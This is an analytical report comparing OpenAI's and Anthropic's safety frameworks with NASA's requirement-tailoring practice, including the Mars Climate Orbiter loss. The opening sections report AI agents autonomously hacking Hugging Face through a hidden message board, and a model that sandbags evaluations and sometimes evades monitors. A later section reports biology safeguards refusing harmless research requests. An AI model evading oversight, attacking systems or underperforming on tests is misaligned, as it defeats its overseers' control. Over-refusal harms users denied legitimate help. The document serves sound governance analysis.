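When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could not have answered him with its February argument, but it could have argued that testing a model is not "large-scale internal deployment", a term the framework does not define.

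The greater issue was whether the models had reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt their further development. Under the cybersecurity definition, a model reaches that level by meeting either of two criteria. The first concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, and the second concerns whole attacks. OpenAI's account of the break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lets readers compare the definition with what happened.

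| Part of the Critical definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **First route:** develops working zero-day exploits without human intervention | Agents exploited at least two unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software | Yes |
| Exploits are "of all severity levels" | Agents obtained full control of one server, but did not demonstrate flaws of every level | Unclear |
| Exploits work in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and a few outside services | Doubtful |
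| **Second route:** devises and executes a novel attack strategy from start to finish | Agents on separate tasks set up a hidden message board, divided the work and broke in | Probably |
| Attacks "hardened targets" | Agents reached production servers, but began with login credentials that were exposed on the internet | Unclear |
| Has only a high-level goal | Agents had hacking exercises to solve, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | Yes |

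Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but that "of all severity levels" could leave room for dispute. OpenAI might say that the models would first have to exploit a more serious class of flaw, such as one giving control over the core of an operating system. Read literally, the phrase would oddly exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws. A more sensible interpretation is that the model's range must extend up to the most severe ones. Even then, an incident can show only which flaws the agents happened to use, so OpenAI would need further tests to find the upper limit of that range.

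The framework's first version set an even higher threshold, requiring exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects". The 2025 revision reduced this to many critical systems but kept the severity requirement.

The case for Critical is stronger under the second route, which does not include that phrase. The main doubts are whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether a group of agents counts as "the model". OpenAI says the message board let agents achieve far more together than any could have alone. But the framework calls for tests that approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, using the best available scaffolds (the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work). An attacker could run hundreds of copies together, so what they can do as a group should count.

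OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. In July, it had promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework after completing its investigation. On 26 August, it attributed the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and called the incident a "warning shot". CyberScoop reported that the accompanying technical report attributed the incident as much to a failure of alignment as to one of security. The technical report also described the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape", using "critical" in its ordinary sense and not as a classification.

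OpenAI answered indirectly a week later, on 3 September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra called Astra the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI must therefore have concluded that the models that did take part were below Critical.

The overview does not explain which part of the definition those models had failed to meet, and OpenAI's descriptions make the difference hard to see. In August it wrote that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses "across multiple computer systems". In September it said it had rated Astra Critical because Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". The second description is stronger, but nobody outside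 the company can check where the boundary between the two lies.

OpenAI took some of the steps that a Critical rating might have led to. It quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest reinforcement-learning runs. Because these steps were voluntary, OpenAI could decide by itself when to resume.

OpenAI accepted the Critical rating for Astra and released the model anyway. The framework allows this once the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The overview lists several new protections, including stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. But the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with, and the overview does not mention the update OpenAI had expected to make before any model reached this level. The halt clause would have been a much stronger commitment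 if OpenAI had written down in advance what would end the halt.

### September 2026: two frameworks and the missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the safety framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In its announcement, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The two documents overlap but differ in scope and requirements.

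| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the EU code |
| Models covered | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold | Frontier models under SB 53 and systemic-risk models under EU law |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes incidents with over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
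| Cybersecurity | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words |
| Loss of control | No tracked category, though self-improvement is one | Three tiers, largely exploratory |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Effect of reaching a level | Specified safeguards, and a halt at Critical | Mitigations "as appropriate", and no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

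In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in any of its major releases since May (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). Their system cards contained ratings under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project objected most to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment, because OpenAI had just experienced that danger.

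The new framework commits OpenAI to less than the accusation suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It says it documents its assessment results in a model report and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere, but it does not expressly promise to state a tier for each model. The framework has no tiers for manipulation. Still, a reader would expect a company with a three-tier scale for its most serious risks to say where its most capable model falls on it. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

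OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This defence is reasonable for cybersecurity, where the definitions of Critical and Tier 3 are almost identical, so anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out its tier.

Nobody can do the same for loss of control, which has no equivalent rating in the Preparedness Framework. One condition for Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's safety overview reports that when testers push Astra to evade monitors, it can underperform on evaluations without being detected and can "sometimes" evade monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra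 meets the condition only if "sometimes" amounts to "reliably". OpenAI published much of the relevant evidence, along with alignment tests on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not publish the judgement that the tiers call for.

Having two frameworks also affects which promises the state can enforce. SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework most naturally applies to the document OpenAI has designated as its SB 53 framework. But OpenAI's most specific commitments, including the halt at Critical and the misalignment safeguards at High, are in the other framework. Forlini says the new framework commits OpenAI to different mitigations for each tier, but its text does not tie any particular safeguard to a tier. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose again today, the Midas Project would have to show that OpenAI had broken a duty to take "appropriate" measures, which is much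 harder than showing that it had skipped a safeguard listed in a table.

The new framework also has a gap in its scope. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released, but they cover internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The research model that led the Hugging Face break-in was never released. Its escape might bring it under the exception for internal models, but only the Preparedness Framework addresses whether its hacking ability required a halt, and Nolan described that framework in July as a voluntary commitment.

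Even so, the Preparedness Framework is arguably legally relevant. In the newer document, OpenAI writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions. A court could find that OpenAI had made at least that appendix part of its legal framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply if OpenAI published a promise and knowingly ignored it, even if the promise appeared outside its legal framework.

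No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the four disputes by early December 2026. OpenAI also does not appear to have published the clearer wording on internal deployment that it promised in February.

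## Anthropic's practice of applying safeguards when a threshold cannot be ruled out

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the benefit of the doubt on autonomy. In May 2025, Anthropic had been more cautious about a similar doubt. It could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the safeguards meant for models that would.

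Anthropic made this decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. Early versions paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

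### When a model needs a full assessment

According to the change notes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from October 2024 Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in how it refined models after initial training. Either trigger was enough on its own. The six-month trigger covered gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, which may add little compute.

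The time limit was originally three months, but Anthropic doubled it because its teams were testing so often that the quality of the tests suffered. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that these tests had badly underestimated its models. Still, omitting those techniques was the more serious lapse, because a model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is.

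The 2024 revision also required Anthropic to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. Inconclusive results now counted against the model because they could not support such a case.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has no compute figure. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report at regular intervals and analyses individual models between reports if they meet certain conditions.

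| Trigger | What Anthropic must assess |
|---|---|
| Three to six months have passed since the last Risk Report | All publicly released models, plus internal models with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Anthropic releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed | That model |
| Anthropic judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | That model, within 30 days |

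A developer can judge whether a model is "significantly more capable" only after some testing, and Anthropic does not define "significantly". In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Under the policy's wording, Opus 5 did not need a separate analysis, although Anthropic tested it and published the results. An overall comparison can hide a large gain in one dangerous subject. The regular reports limit this risk, because a public model can go without a full assessment for only about six months.

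The gap is larger for internal models. Risk Reports include them because of risks from misalignment or automated research, but not because of their weapons capabilities. Anthropic presumably does not expect its staff to build a weapon, but someone could steal an internal model, and the stolen copy would lack the filters that protect a public product.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

A model reaches the threshold at issue in May 2025 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

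Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic combined several kinds of indirect evidence, described in its *System card* (2025) for Opus 4. It ran uplift trials, which compare how people do with and without a model's help, on the planning needed to acquire a biological weapon. Specialists probed the model for dangerous advice. Other tests covered virology, including questions with images, and whether the model could get around the screening meant to stop dangerous DNA orders. Anthropic also gave the model general biology research tasks and short computational ones.

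Each kind of test gives only partial evidence of whether a model could help a beginner build a weapon. A high score in virology shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it in a laboratory. An uplift trial comes closer because it involves real people, but a good written plan does not show that they could carry it out. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3 without claiming to have shown that the threshold had been reached.

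A simple calculation shows when this kind of caution makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, E the cost of wrongly excluding it from the safeguards and I the cost of wrongly including it. If the safeguards work, leaving them off has an expected cost of p × E, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × I. Applying them is better when

p > I / (I + E).

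If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 99 times as much harm as applying them to a safe one, the developer should apply them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Waiting until the model is more likely than not to be dangerous makes sense only if the two errors are equally harmful. Tests do not produce a reliable value for this probability, but the potential harm from weapons that could kill thousands of people clearly justifies a low standard of proof.

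The ASL-3 safeguards make the model's knowledge harder to get at but do not remove it. Anthropic had outlined its plans for them in October 2024. Separate AI models called classifiers check each request, as well as the answer while the main model is still writing it. Slower monitoring looks for misuse that the classifiers missed. A model that uses little compute scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff respond to new jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards. Vetted users can get exemptions.

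Other ASL-3 measures protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights to expose intruders.

### A narrower list of attackers

On 14 May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed which attackers ASL-3 security had to withstand. It called the change a minor revision to a footnote. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders even if no government was involved.

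Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological threat it was worried about involves large numbers of people using the model without safeguards, which is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any question) than from theft. Second, few employees would be able to steal the weights, so they add little to the overall risk. Another ASL-3 threshold, for automated AI research, concerned AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

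The first reason is sound but incomplete. A jailbreak posted online needs no inside help, but a thief could also post the weights online, and anyone with enough hardware could then run the model without classifiers. One theft could therefore lead to the situation Anthropic feared. Even if few employees are capable of theft, the risk may not be small, because those employees know the defences best.

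Anthropic narrowed the standard just before first having to meet it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its security would have satisfied the earlier version. The change did not necessarily weaken the protections. The October 2024 plans included measures against insiders, such as simulated insider attacks, and Anthropic could have kept all of them. But after 14 May, Anthropic could meet its own standard even if a sophisticated employee stole the weights.

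### The two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now calls the threshold from the Opus 4 decision CB-1. A higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
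| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's planned response | ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong, on a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |

For CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has access only to the best models of 2023. This baseline stays fixed as models improve, unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk.

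However, Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2. In March 2025, it defined this higher threshold in terms of helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026, it revised the threshold again, to "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same model, but Fable is for the public and has stronger safeguards, while Mythos is only for approved organisations. Anthropic (2026) judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment". The new definition may well be better, but Anthropic introduced it just before a close decision, which gives outsiders reason to ask how the model would have done under the old one.

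Anthropic was still somewhat uncertain in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model below CB-2 as well. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case for this placement rested on exercises in which people worked with the model. In these, the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Such exercises are closer to the real threat than automated tests are, but they take more time and depend on who takes part and who grades the results.

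Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Such a comparison is reasonable for a similar model, but it makes the judgement about Opus 5.5 only as reliable as the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1.

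The results were stronger for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's description of an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

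But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The low feasibility scores support this decision, because they suggest that the model cannot replace an expert who can tell a team which ideas will work.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden change. He expects someone to find a way around the models' weaknesses eventually, and wants Anthropic to say what result would have triggered the threshold. Without a stated cut-off, Anthropic can describe each improvement as modest and each remaining weakness as decisive. The time saved nearly doubled in under two months, and nobody outside the company knows how much further it would have to rise to trigger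 the threshold, or whether it matters at all while feasibility stays low.

Anthropic has treated doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it applied safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower one. In 2026, it acknowledged uncertainty about the higher one, CB-2, but did not treat its models as having reached it. By the calculation above, CB-2 should require less proof, because a weapon that causes another pandemic would do more harm. Anthropic could reply that the models' poor judgement was evidence that they fell short of CB-2, whereas its tests of Opus 4 had left the question open.

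In practice, Anthropic took much of the precaution without declaring that the CB-2 threshold applied. It released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with "expanded" biology safeguards, which resemble its planned response to CB-2. But the approved organisations that use Mythos work with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's plan to advise policymakers on detecting such threats also does not take effect without the declaration.

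### What the safeguards cost users

If a model is in fact below the threshold, applying the safeguards restricts its users unnecessarily. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5, at launch, passed certain biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to help translate a widely used program for analysing RNA data into another programming language. Fable immediately flagged the request as a safety concern and offered to send it to Opus 4.8, although Patro was not trying to learn about a pathogen.

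In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic later concluded most of the original blocks had not protected anyone.

The safeguards still hindered some legitimate use. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio runs a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, written by specialists and sorted by risk, that measures how often a model refuses hazardous prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The model was still failing to help with a large share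 of legitimate questions.

Vetting can reduce this drawback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos. This helps an established laboratory more than a student or a lone programmer. Vetting must also screen out experts who intend harm. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If Anthropic is right about them, it isn't safe to lift the safeguards on the basis of scientific credentials alone.

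"Cannot rule out" also stops separating one model from another as models improve, because fewer tests can clear them and the safeguards eventually apply to every new model by default. This has largely happened at CB-1, and the debate is now about CB-2. Anthropic met the same problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

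### Who can change the rules

Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. That could well happen, but the argument also makes Anthropic's precautions depend partly on its view of its competitors, as OpenAI's do.

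A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if, among other things, AI doubles the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It said the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may just continue. In November, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold, and cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold. Under the July wording, even a threefold speed-up would not meet the threshold if other factors held total progress steady.

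Outside reviewers could test such judgements, but the policy guarantees a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can request a review in other cases, but the policy does not require one for a close decision about CB-2.

California's SB 53 adds little pressure here. Like OpenAI, Anthropic addresses the law in a separate document, so the promises in this policy are probably harder for the state to enforce.

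A voluntary policy also lets a company do more than it promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit and sets no test for when such a pause should end.

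## How NASA adjusts requirements to a project, and the Mars Climate Orbiter

At Anthropic, two of the company's own officers decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. NASA makes similar decisions on every mission, because its requirements are general and it has to work out which ones a particular spacecraft needs. NASA calls this tailoring. A project can tailor its requirements heavily, but it has to record what it changed and why, and people outside the project have to agree.

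NASA sets out its software requirements in NPR 7150.2D. A project assigns each piece of software a class from A to F, and a table shows which requirements apply to each class by default. The project then fills in a "requirements mapping matrix", which records whether it will meet each requirement, change it or treat it as not applicable. According to *SWE-121*, a page of NASA's software handbook, a matrix with the right signatures also serves as the formal request for relief from requirements. The page recommends recording the reasons too, because staff on earlier projects kept reopening technical questions when nobody could remember why they had settled them.

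If a team overlooks a requirement in the table, the requirement still applies. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer that decides an event is not a reportable incident does not have to write anything down.

The weak point is classification, because if a project puts a program in too low a class, the table removes requirements before anyone has to justify removing them. NASA's *SWE-126* therefore lists checking the class first among the duties of the officials who review a matrix.

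### Who has to agree

NASA calls these officials technical authorities. They are engineers and safety specialists who do not report to the project manager, so they are not responsible for keeping the project on budget. Besides checking the class, they confirm that each requirement marked "not applicable" is irrelevant or impossible to apply. For any other change, they judge whether the risks are acceptable, and they can refuse the change. The project manager must formally accept the risk as well, and some changes need further agreement.

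| Requirement the project wants to change | Who must agree, besides the project manager |
|---|---|
| Most software requirements | The engineering and safety authorities at the project's NASA centre |
| Cybersecurity | Also the agency's information security officer |
| Anything with health or medical implications | Also the health and medical authority |
| Independent verification, or the rating of a developer's methods | The centre's authorities, then the chief engineer's and safety offices at headquarters |
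| Anything that creates a risk to human safety | Also the people who would bear the risk, or their official spokesperson |

NASA can do what the last row describes because it usually knows who is in danger, such as the crew of a spacecraft. An AI developer could not collect signatures from everyone its model might harm, but it could ask someone to speak for them, as NASA allows. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not give anyone that role.

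NASA has weakened one part of the process. Revision B of its software rules required technical authorities to review tailored requirements whenever a project's software plans or technical scope changed. NASA's *SWE-150* shows that revision C dropped this duty. The handbook still recommends a fresh review after a change of about 10% or more, or after other triggers such as a new supplier, a change of class or a plan to reuse the software on another mission. A project can now skip that review without breaking the rules.

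### Tailoring, waivers and requirements that do not apply

In NPR 7150.2D, "tailoring" covers every kind of relief from a requirement, including permission to ignore it. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (NASA-STD-8709.20, 2010) uses the word more narrowly. A project may tailor a safety requirement only if the new version fully meets the intent of the original and adds no risk. Otherwise the project needs a deviation or a waiver.

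Suppose a safety requirement says that a technician must inspect every fuel line and sign a paper record.

| | Not applicable | Tailoring | Deviation or waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the project argues | The requirement is irrelevant or impossible to apply | A revised requirement does the same job with no added risk | The project should be released from the requirement, even if risk rises |
| Example | The spacecraft has no fuel lines | The technician signs an electronic record instead | Nobody inspects the lines |
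| What it must provide | A documented and peer-reviewed analysis | A documented and peer-reviewed revision | A description of the risks, and a plan for reducing any increase |

Deviations and waivers differ only in timing. A project asks for a deviation before NASA puts the requirement under configuration control (formal control over changes) and for a waiver afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration also grants waivers to the private companies whose launches it licenses.

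The first column matters most for scope. A NASA project team that thinks a safety requirement does not apply must prove it in writing and have other experts check the proof. When OpenAI decided that its misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave its reasons in a note in the system card, after its own advisory group had agreed.

NASA also separates approving a request from accepting the risk. A safety official decides whether the relief is within the agency's policy. A manager senior to the person who made the request then decides whether to accept the risk, and the project cannot go ahead unless they do. This makes it harder for one person under pressure to let a bad request through.

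Local centres make most decisions, but NASA's chief of safety must personally approve relief from certain requirements, including those on space debris, launching radioactive materials and spacecraft that carry people. If someone files a dissenting opinion against a local decision, the chief decides the case instead of the local official.

In an emergency, staff can obtain a waiver on the spot, even by spoken agreement. The waiver covers only the immediate operation and lasts for a set period, and the usual officials must review it as soon as possible.

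### Why projects tailor, and what goes wrong

The simplest reason for tailoring is that no project could sensibly follow every standard in full. *Standards Tailoring Code of Conduct* (Braun, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a test standard for launch and space vehicles that is 145 pages long and has 788 statements of what a contractor "shall" do. Some contracts involve dozens of such standards. Many of these requirements don't suit a given mission, and a few can do harm, since too much testing can damage hardware. Standards also lag behind technology. A requirement written for one expensive satellite may make little sense for a large group of cheap ones, where losing one matters less.

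NASA makes a similar allowance for small projects, which may not have the staff to request relief one requirement at a time. A NASA centre can ask for a generic waiver that covers several small projects at once. This saves work, but the officials who approve the waiver cannot look closely at each project.

Braun and Harris wrote their code with engineers from four space companies for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes. They worry mainly about delay, deadlock and cost. In their account, a contractor's expert edits hundreds of requirements and sends them to the customer, whose advisers are reluctant to give up proven practices. The two sides then argue for weeks or months. Some customers expect the assurance of a flagship mission for the price of a cheap one. Others settle the standards only after signing the contract, when a new requirement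 can mean redoing work or ordering parts again.

The code's remedies are a small team, an agreed end date and a chair who can settle any dispute. Nobody else has a veto, and members should appeal the chair's decisions only in rare cases of extreme concern. The team must also define in advance what it means for a contractor to "meet the intent" of a standard, and write down everything it agrees on. These last two rules do guard against wrongly excluding requirements, because without them a contractor could claim that its usual practice was good enough and leave no evidence to check.

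Two other rules make wrong exclusion more likely. Under the code, a standard counts as not applicable unless the team explicitly imposes it, so a standard that everyone forgets doesn't apply, whereas a forgotten requirement in NASA's table still would. Braun and colleagues also advise teams to start from the minimum acceptable level of assurance and add to it, instead of starting from the maximum and cutting back. This saves effort on a low-cost mission, but it also means that something can be left out without anyone noticing, because nobody has to propose each omission as they would when cutting back.

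The code and NASA's safety standard also differ on who should decide. Braun and colleagues want the chair to weigh technical needs against cost and schedule, and they discourage a purely technical lead. NASA assigns those considerations to different people. The code's approach is faster, and it is reasonable when the worst outcome is the loss of a satellite that the customer knowingly bought at a low price. NASA's approach is safer when a mistake would harm other people.

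### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study the planet's weather and relay signals from a lander due to arrive about ten weeks after the orbiter. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, which made the wheels build up momentum. The orbiter fired small thrusters from time to time to remove that momentum, and each firing also changed its course slightly. A program on the ground called Small Forces then calculated the size of each push and put it in a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out where the orbiter was.

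The size of a push is its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The project's interface specification, which set the file's format and units, required newton-seconds. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that Small Forces wrote pound-force seconds instead. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, a separate review group, traced the incorrect data to Lockheed Martin.

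A made-up firing shows how such a small error can grow. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch. If a firing delivered 1 pound-force second, or 4.45 newton-seconds, the orbiter's speed changed by

4.45 / 629 ≈ 0.0071 metres per second.

The navigation software would read the same figure as 1 newton-second and calculate

1 / 629 ≈ 0.0016 metres per second.

The missing 0.0055 metres per second would put the orbiter about 14 kilometres from its calculated position after 30 days, ignoring gravity and any later correction. The real orbiter fired its thrusters for this purpose 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn it over once a day to cancel out the effect of the sunlight, but later dropped the turns as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

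The project had several chances to find the error. For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of unrelated formatting faults. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they saw signs that the files underestimated the firings. Leveson notes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the team kept relying on the supposedly repaired software without extra manual checks. The navigators discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing them in the project's formal problem-reporting system, so nobody had a duty to resolve them.

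The error was also hard to see from Earth. Navigators measured the orbiter's speed from the shift in its radio signal, which reveals only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. But the orbiter's own software used the right units and regularly sent its results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA thought that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

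On 15 September the team made its last planned course correction, which should have brought the orbiter within 226 kilometres of the Martian surface at its first closest approach. Over the next week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and in the final hour to as little as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared one. The orbiter passed behind Mars on 23 September and never made contact again. NASA later corrected the units and calculated that it had come within 57 kilometres of the surface.

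In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the lab's director, Edward Stone, spoke of an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The investigators also focused on why nobody had caught it. Neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end, by following its output into the navigation software, and could not tell whether anyone independent had checked it. In NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for staff training, Tom Gavin of JPL blames "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it".

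### Whether the program had been left out of scope

The units error breached a requirement that was in scope. The interface specification covered the file, and the investigators describe no exemption or waiver. By contrast, the software specification for the Ariane 5 rocket that Europe lost in 1996 left out data about the rocket's flight path.

The project may still have wrongly excluded the program from the stricter checks for mission-critical software. Two early sources leave this open. The Phase I report mentions inadequate training in recognising and handling Small Forces as mission-critical software, which implies that the program was critical but doesn't show how the project had classified it. NASA's *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)* (2000), an entry in the agency's database of lessons, advises projects to identify mission-critical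 software and require its staff to attend major design reviews and help review test results. The entry's summary does not mention how the project had treated this program.

The investigation board's second report, published in March 2000, is much clearer. NASA (2000) found that the project had not classified the ground software that affected navigation as mission-critical. It added that "a rigorous approach to the definition of mission-critical software" might have prevented the loss, because the software would then have received the right level of review.

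Both verification and scoping failed. Verification was the more direct failure, because the requirement for metric units applied whatever the program's category, and an ordinary check of the file against the specification would have revealed the error. The scoping failure helps explain why nobody made that check. Still, a stricter category might not have saved the orbiter. According to the same report, the project tested the program on its own and the navigation calculations afterwards, and missed the error both times despite evidence of an anomaly.

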